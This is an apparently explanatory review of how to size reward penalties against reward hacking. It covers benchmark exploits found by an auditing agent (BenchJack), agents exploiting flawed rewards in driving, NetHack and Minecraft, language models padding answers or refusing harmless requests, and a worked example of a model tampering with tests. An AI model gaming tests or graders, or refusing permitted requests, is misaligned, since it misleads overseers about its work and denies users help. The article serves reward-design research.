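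Two features of the reward may explain why. The penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as the suspension of an account, so a plan that avoided those outcomes lost nothing, however large the penalty. The training reward also depended on how the plans ranked, not on the gaps between their scores. Raising a penalty from 5 to 20 times its original size therefore made no difference unless it changed the ranking or stopped a plan from beating the record.

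### Why some benchmarks became resistant

Patches were more successful in a study of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI agents. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's scoring and then write an exploit that scores highly without doing the tasks. The team audited ten benchmarks, with tasks such as repairing software and using websites, and the exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine.

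A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions. A designer who tested only the original exploits would have missed them. The share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell by more than half in only four of the benchmarks.

The team continued to patch and audit those four benchmarks for up to three rounds in total. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100 percent to below 10 percent in all four, and to 0 in WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

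Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. The benchmarks that patches could protect, they say, keep the agent well separated from the grader (the program that scores it), score results by fixed rules and accept output only in a strict format. In weaker designs, the agent and the grader might run in the same process. A patch can block one way of interfering with the grader, but others remain as long as the agent can reach the grader. They argue that benchmarks with such weaknesses need a redesign.

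This explanation is plausible, but their classification of flaws doesn't predict which benchmarks a patch could protect. SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, was among the four that improved, although its main flaws included poor separation between agent and grader. Terminal-Bench had the same main flaw and was still easy to exploit after its patch. How severe a flaw is, or how easily a patch could correct it, may matter more than its type.

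In the six benchmarks that improved less, as in Liu and colleagues' regulations, a patch stopped one exploit but left the underlying flaw, which supported others. The four that improved more had an advantage few regulations share, because their designers can change the program that awards the score, and many of the tasks have a result this program can check directly, such as whether a file has the right contents. In Liu and colleagues' settings, the patches only added prohibitions to a text. The scoring criteria that had rewarded the old loophole stayed the same, so they could still reward any plan that got around the new wording.

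The two studies also measure success differently. Liu and colleagues count every loophole found during training, a total that cannot fall, while Wang and colleagues report the share of tasks that remain exploitable after each patch. The share of exploitable tasks in a benchmark could therefore shrink while the total number of loopholes found kept growing.

BenchJack's results are also harder to interpret for a policy in training. BenchJack can read the benchmark's code and works from a list of known types of flaw, so it may find exploits that trial and error would take a long time to reach. But it made only a few attempts on each version, while a policy in training may make millions. A result of 0 percent means one auditor found no working exploit after at most three rounds of patches. That result doesn't show that the patched benchmark still accepts every honest solution, which a designer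 would need to check before using the benchmark as a reward.

### What changes when agents become more capable

A repair that works for one agent can fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments and varied the agents' capability, for example through network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, because they exploited the flaws more fully than weaker agents did. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. They did not test cutting the reward of a shortcut, but their result suggests that a designer who checks a repaired reward on a small model may miss loopholes that a larger one would use.

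A more recent case comes from the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed. A newer agent, trained with a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress, passed the success check 40 percent of the time without ever going down to look for the Oracle. It had learned to enter a state in which monsters changed their appearance at random, and the check accepted any neighbouring monster that looked like the Oracle. According to Dharna and colleagues, the earlier methods had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that the new reward had made the agent better at exploring. Testing the success check only with the earlier agents would therefore not have revealed the problem.

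Greater ability can also make a loophole less attractive, because it raises the value of the intended behaviour. In an OpenAI project, agents playing the building game Minecraft earned reward for obtaining items, and a glitch let them collect this reward without making the item. An agent first trained on general recordings of human play learned to use the glitch. The items it obtained this way were useless, so it couldn't make the better tools that would have earned more reward later.

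Another agent didn't get stuck using the glitch, even though nobody had cut the reward for it. This agent started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always make basic tools. The researchers suggest that an agent abandons the glitch once it can reach the later rewards often enough, because using the glitch then lowers its total reward for the episode.

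## How should the new reward be sized?

The break-even conditions show which behaviour earns the most under a given set of rewards. To size a cut, a designer decides which behaviour should earn the most, and at what success rate, then works backwards to rewards that give that result. The simplest check, which needs no training, is to add up the rewards for a few complete episodes and see whether the totals fall in the right order.

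### Comparing a completed drive, a crash and a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten closely and could estimate returns for nine. For each of the nine rewards, they compared a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the completed drive first and the crash last.

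If a reward gives the same order, there is a success rate p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Knox and colleagues call this the *indifference point*:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for an episode. In their example, a successful drive earns 10, a crash −10 and a parked car −5. If p is the probability of a successful drive, driving and parking have the same expected reward when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 0.25, or three crashes for every success. An agent that maximises this reward should drive if its chance of success is above 0.25. On a 1-kilometre route, with every crash halfway along, an agent at that threshold would crash on average once every 0.83 kilometres.

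The designer can also fix p and solve for the crash reward. If people would accept one crash in a hundred trips, p is 0.99, and the crash reward has to be (−5 − 9.9)/0.01 = −1,490 instead of −10.

Seven of the nine published rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows three of those seven and the two that gave the parked car the higher return.

| Task | Success | Crash halfway | Parked | Indifference point |
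|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | none |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | none |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 549.6 | 174.8 | −3,711 | none |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 83% |
| Driving through a crowd | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 | 96% |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper prints −516, but its reward formula and assumed speed give −2,342, which is also the value that produces its 96 percent.)

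On the roundabout, a car driving at the best speed earns a reward of about 5 every tenth of a second. A crash subtracts 10, about as much as the car earns in two tenths of a second. With the motion planner, a stationary car loses almost 17 per second for missing its target speed, so even a guaranteed crash gives a higher total reward than idling.

A completed drive still earned the most under all nine rewards, so ranking a crash above staying parked doesn't make crashing the best policy for a competent driver. However, it gives an incompetent driver no incentive to stay parked.

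The two rewards with the right order are also lenient, with indifference points of one crash every 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres. Even under the stricter one, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still count as acceptable. At the intersection, the crash penalty has to be about 1.8 times the number of successful trips the designer wants per crash. The published penalty of 10 therefore requires only about five successful trips per crash, and requiring 1,000 would take a penalty of about 1,800.

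A car that can't yet drive might respond to such a penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but would not lower the final penalty to avoid it. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty during training, as in the work on walking robots.

Their totals leave out discounting, which is fine for judging whether a reward describes the right goal, but a designer who wants to predict what training will do should include it. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away is discounted to 5 percent of its full value. Step length also matters, because halving it doubles the total of any reward given at every step but leaves a one-off penalty unchanged. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so few readers could have done this calculation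 from the published text.

### Sweeping values or adjusting the penalty automatically

Arithmetic can suggest values for the new reward, but a sweep shows what agents do at each value. In Countdown-Code, testing three penalties was enough to show that larger ones worked better within that range, but not to find where a penalty becomes too large, since none of the three was too large.

The main obstacle to testing several values of the reward is training time. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Testing five values with five seeds each would occupy that equipment for about 250 days. Shorter runs may end while the policy is in a temporary phase, such as the softmax agent's period of doing nothing before it learned the task. Sweeping one reward also finds its best value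 only for the current values of the other rewards.

A designer can instead choose how much of the shortcut to tolerate and let the penalty adjust itself. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that had learned to exploit flaws in a learned reward, for example by padding their answers or refusing harmless requests. They trained a network to distinguish the trained model's answers from the original model's, which gave an estimate of what training had rewarded. They then split the network's score into features and marked those that were unusually strong in known bad examples. H, the total from the marked features, measures how much reward the model gets from shortcuts.

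Training maximises the rest of the score minus λH, where λ is the penalty's current weight. The weight changes by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(H − ε))

where H is averaged over the model's answers, ε is the limit, and α sets how fast the weight moves. Beigi and colleagues typically set the limit at 10 to 20 percent of the original H. Suppose that H starts at 2, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. The first update raises λ from 0 to 0.17. If H then falls to 1, the next update raises λ to 0.24. Once H is down to 0.1, each update lowers λ by 0.02.

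The comparison below also includes a version that gives no reward for the marked features and one that subtracts a fixed multiple of H. The first two columns come from a test with a known true reward, and the others from a test on excessive refusals.

| Repair | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
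| No reward for shortcuts | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Adjusted penalty | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |

Removing the shortcut's reward produced most of the improvement, and adding a penalty helped a little more. Adjusting the penalty automatically worked about as well as keeping it constant, and it doesn't require tuning the weight by hand. All the repairs were made by further training a model that had already learned the shortcuts, and the true reward still rose, which is encouraging for designers who can't retrain from scratch.

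The method depends on measuring the shortcut. Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each problem, and they acknowledge that this makes the method less useful against shortcuts nobody has anticipated. The method also caps the shortcut only on average, so a model could stay below the cap while using the shortcut on every hard question.

An agent that does nothing also stays within the limit. In the earlier example with a 30 percent success rate, where doing nothing was better than attempting the task, the rule would raise λ until the shortcut earned less than 0. The agent would then stop acting, H would fall below the limit, and λ would stop rising.

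### Training one policy on many penalties

Some recent driving simulators give each car its own reward weights and include them in the policy's observations. A single policy then learns to drive recklessly when the collision penalty is small and carefully when it is large, and the designer chooses which weights to use after training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used this method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They drew the weights for collisions, leaving the road and crossing red lights separately and uniformly between 0 and 1.

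This single run comes close to a sweep over reward weights. Cars often left the road when the weight on doing so was very low, but weights above about 0.25 made no further difference. Pairs of cars that both had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of crashes. At least one car had such a low weight in 49 percent of crashes, compared with about 19 percent of random pairs. A careful driver's own weight made little difference when the other car was reckless.

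These curves are complicated by the fact that a collision also ended a car's episode if its collision weight was 0.5 or more. The same rule applied to leaving the road. The total penalty for a crash jumps at a weight of 0.5 because the car also loses its later rewards.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) randomised twelve coefficients in the same way. They drew the weights on collisions and leaving the road from 0 to 3, then fixed both at 3 for a setting they describe as a careful driver. That setting also gives speeding a weight of 0, so choosing values after training still takes judgement about each one.

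The range of weights has to include a useful value, and the policy needs enough training near the chosen setting. Sisask and colleagues tested their cars with all the weights at their maximum, but in training only one car in 1,000 would have had all three safety weights in the top tenth of their ranges. Their main model trained on 57 years of simulated driving, and a thousandth of that is still about three weeks. A smaller project might have almost no training near the maximum.

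Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't help if the penalty doesn't cover the behaviour. In training, a car lost reward for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator, all with the weight at its maximum, and attributed 16 percent to this loophole. Most of the others happened because the two simulators treated a changing light differently. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would change where the penalty applies as well as its size.

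Like Countdown-Code, these experiments don't show how a policy that has already learned a shortcut would respond to a cut in the shortcut's reward, because each penalty applied from the start of the cars' training.

### Paying by rank

If the designer can't say how much worse one outcome is than another, it may be easier to rank the outcomes and base each reward on its rank. This prevents an unusually large reward, like the one for the mothership in Time Pilot, from dominating the rest.

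The order still implies a break-even point. Suppose the designer ranks success first, doing nothing second, honest failure third and the shortcut last, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 3p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 2 only if p is above 1/2. If honest failure ranks above doing nothing, an attempt earns at least 2 and doing nothing earns 1, so the agent should always try. That may suit a programming problem, but for a self-driving car it would rank a crash above staying parked. Requiring a 99% chance of success before an attempt would take unequal steps between the rewards, so the designer would have to choose their sizes again.

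Rewarding agents by their rank within a group also gives the highest reward to the best shortcut when no agent in the group solves the task, and it can hide a change in the penalty, as in the simulated regulations. These objections rest mostly on arithmetic. A direct test would give the same agents ranked and unranked versions of one reward.

### Learning the correction from comparisons

Comparisons between episodes can also determine the size of a cut. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, which keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method repeats four steps:

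1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect episodes from that policy and from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or one that imitates people.
3. Ask which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far and start again.

Suppose that circling the lagoon earns 50, racing earns 40, and people prefer racing. The correction could raise the reward for racing or lower the reward for circling. The method favours lowering it, by minimising

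preference error + w₁ × (g² for pairs the original reward ranks correctly) + w₂ × (g² for the better episode in pairs it ranks wrongly)

where g is the total correction to an episode, and the g² terms are averages. The second term discourages changes where the original reward was already right. The third discourages raising the reward of the better episode, so most of the correction falls on behaviour that earned too much. Both weights shrink over time, so the method can still raise a reward that was too low.

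The preference error determines how far apart the two rewards end up. In the model, people choose racing with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much more racing earns than circling. If they choose it nine times in ten, the best fit is d = 2.2. Either raising the reward for racing to 52.2 or lowering the reward for circling to 37.8 would give this difference, but the third term favours lowering the reward for circling.

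This cut might still leave standing still or a second loophole as the best choice. If so, the policy would produce that behaviour in the next round, people would compare it with the reference policy's behaviour, and the correction could lower its reward too. None of the methods above has a step for correcting an unexpected behaviour that replaces the shortcut.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks with known flaws:

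- **Pandemic policy:** the reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules when infections were low.
- **Insulin dosing:** the reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.
- **Motorway traffic:** the reward was average speed, and the automated cars blocked a slip road to keep other vehicles off the motorway.
- **Watering tomatoes:** standing at a sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered.

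Each score is an average over three seeds, on a scale where the reference policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 1. The repaired policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks. After two corrections, they were well ahead of every alternative in three tasks and level with the best one in the traffic task. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, including methods that learned a whole reward from comparisons.

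Both parts of the method contributed. An ordinary preference loss gave lower and less stable results in every task. Other repair methods given the new loss still needed more comparisons in every task except traffic. The method matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialised reference policy, so the reference doesn't have to be good.

The preferences came from a simulation based on the true reward, with some random errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. That would rule out passivity wherever the reference policy does useful work, but the proof assumes error-free preferences between every pair of episodes, which no real project would have.

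### Tuning by hand and by search

Most designers change a reward, train an agent, watch it and change the reward again. Of the teams whose papers Knox and colleagues reviewed, eight described their design process, and all eight worked this way. Cutting a reward after noticing a shortcut is a step in the same process.

Knox and colleagues suspect that this can overfit the reward, so that it works with the algorithm and training time used to tune it but not with others. For example, a designer may tune on short runs and then train the final agent for much longer. A comparison of algorithms would also favour the one used for tuning. They knew of no research on the consequences when they wrote. They see no problem with changing a reward when the agent's behaviour has revealed something about the goal. By that standard, a designer can justify cutting the reward for a shortcut, but should be warier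 of adjusting the amount until one particular agent behaves.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired rewards still worked when they trained new policies with different seeds. Longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the policy eventually got worse. A reward can therefore look repaired at one length of training and fail at another. These experiments don't test whether a reward tuned for one algorithm fails with a different one.

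The Gran Turismo project automated trial and error. A language model wrote several reward functions, including the weights on their parts, from a text description. The system discarded those that disagreed most with earlier judgements about driving and trained an agent on each of the rest. A second model then used video and driving data to compare the agents. A person commented on the winner before the next round.

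The filter gives each reward function a score of (2P − n)/n, where P is how many of the n earlier judgements it matches. A function that matches 80 of 100 scores 0.6. This saves training time but can miss a penalty of the wrong size, because penalties of 20 and 40 score the same if they put the episodes in the same order. The filter also uses the average reward per step. If every step earns −1, an agent that crashes after two steps and one that drives for ten both average −1, although the first has the higher return.

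The project reports an agent that performs similarly to GT Sophy, whose reward took reinforcement learning experts and game designers a long time to tune. The test covered one car on one track. The search also chose rewards after 300 rounds of training but trained the final agents for 1,500, the kind of change that worries Knox and colleagues.

### A worked sizing exercise

Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests on a programming problem, −0.1 for a wrong answer and 0 for saying that it can't solve the problem. It has learned to pass by tampering with the tests. A detector catches 90 percent of tampering but also flags 5 percent of correct, honest solutions. The designer wants to give any flagged answer a reward of s.

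**List the outcomes.** With a success rate of p, the expected rewards are:

- **Tampering:** 0.9s + 0.1
- **Honest attempt:** p(0.95 + 0.05s) − 0.1(1 − p)
- **Declining:** 0

This step is arithmetic, and it covers only the outcomes the designer has thought of.

To estimate the success rates, the designer makes the test files read-only and has the current model try the problems. Suppose it solves 40 percent of the easier ones and 10 percent of the harder ones. These measurements have errors, so if the 10 percent comes from 20 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate for the harder problems could plausibly be between 7 and 15 percent.

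The new reward, s, can be sized by computing the range in which an honest attempt earns more than both tampering and declining. That range is −16 to 0.25 on the easier problems and −1 to about −0.11 on the harder ones. The upper limit keeps tampering from earning more than an honest attempt, and the lower one is needed because the detector flags some honest solutions by mistake.

| Payment for a flagged answer (s) | Best choice on easier problems | Best choice on harder problems |
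|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | tamper | tamper |
| 0 | attempt | tamper |
| −0.5 | attempt | attempt |
| −2 | attempt | decline |
| −20 | decline | decline |

Setting s to −0.5 looks right, but at that value an attempt on the harder problems is worth only 0.0025 more than declining. If the true success rate on those problems is below about 9.6 percent, no value of s makes an honest attempt the best choice. Removing the penalty for wrong answers helps much more than adjusting s. Without the penalty, an honest attempt is the best choice at a success rate of 7 percent for any s between −19 and about −0.04. However, the model then no longer gains by admitting that it can't solve a problem.

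This arithmetic assumes that training finds the best policy. The experiments on abstention give it some support, but it is less reliable when the model almost never makes an honest attempt, or when training rescales rewards within a group, since rewards of −0.5 and −2 may then have the same effect.

**The sweep should include values on both sides.** If the designer keeps the original penalty for wrong answers, each of the five reward values in the table should produce a different pattern, so they are good values to test. Each value needs several seeds. If a value makes one run in five go passive, a test with five seeds has a 33 percent chance of missing it, and a test with ten has an 11 percent chance. Where the budget allows, the designer should start some runs from the tampering model and others from an earlier checkpoint, because evidence from a few runs suggests that the starting point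 matters.

For every run, the designer records how often the model solves a problem honestly, tries honestly but gets it wrong, declines it, or passes by tampering, with separate figures for easier and harder problems. Counting wrong answers separately from refusals matters because a model that tries and fails is not passive. Someone also has to read a random sample of the passing answers to look for new loopholes. If a sample of 60 contains none, the true share of passing answers that use one is probably below 5 percent.

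The designer then trains again with the chosen reward, using new seeds, longer runs and problems that were not used to choose it. Repeating the training with a second algorithm would directly test Knox and colleagues' suspicion. If the result changes, the reward may suit only the setup in which it was chosen.
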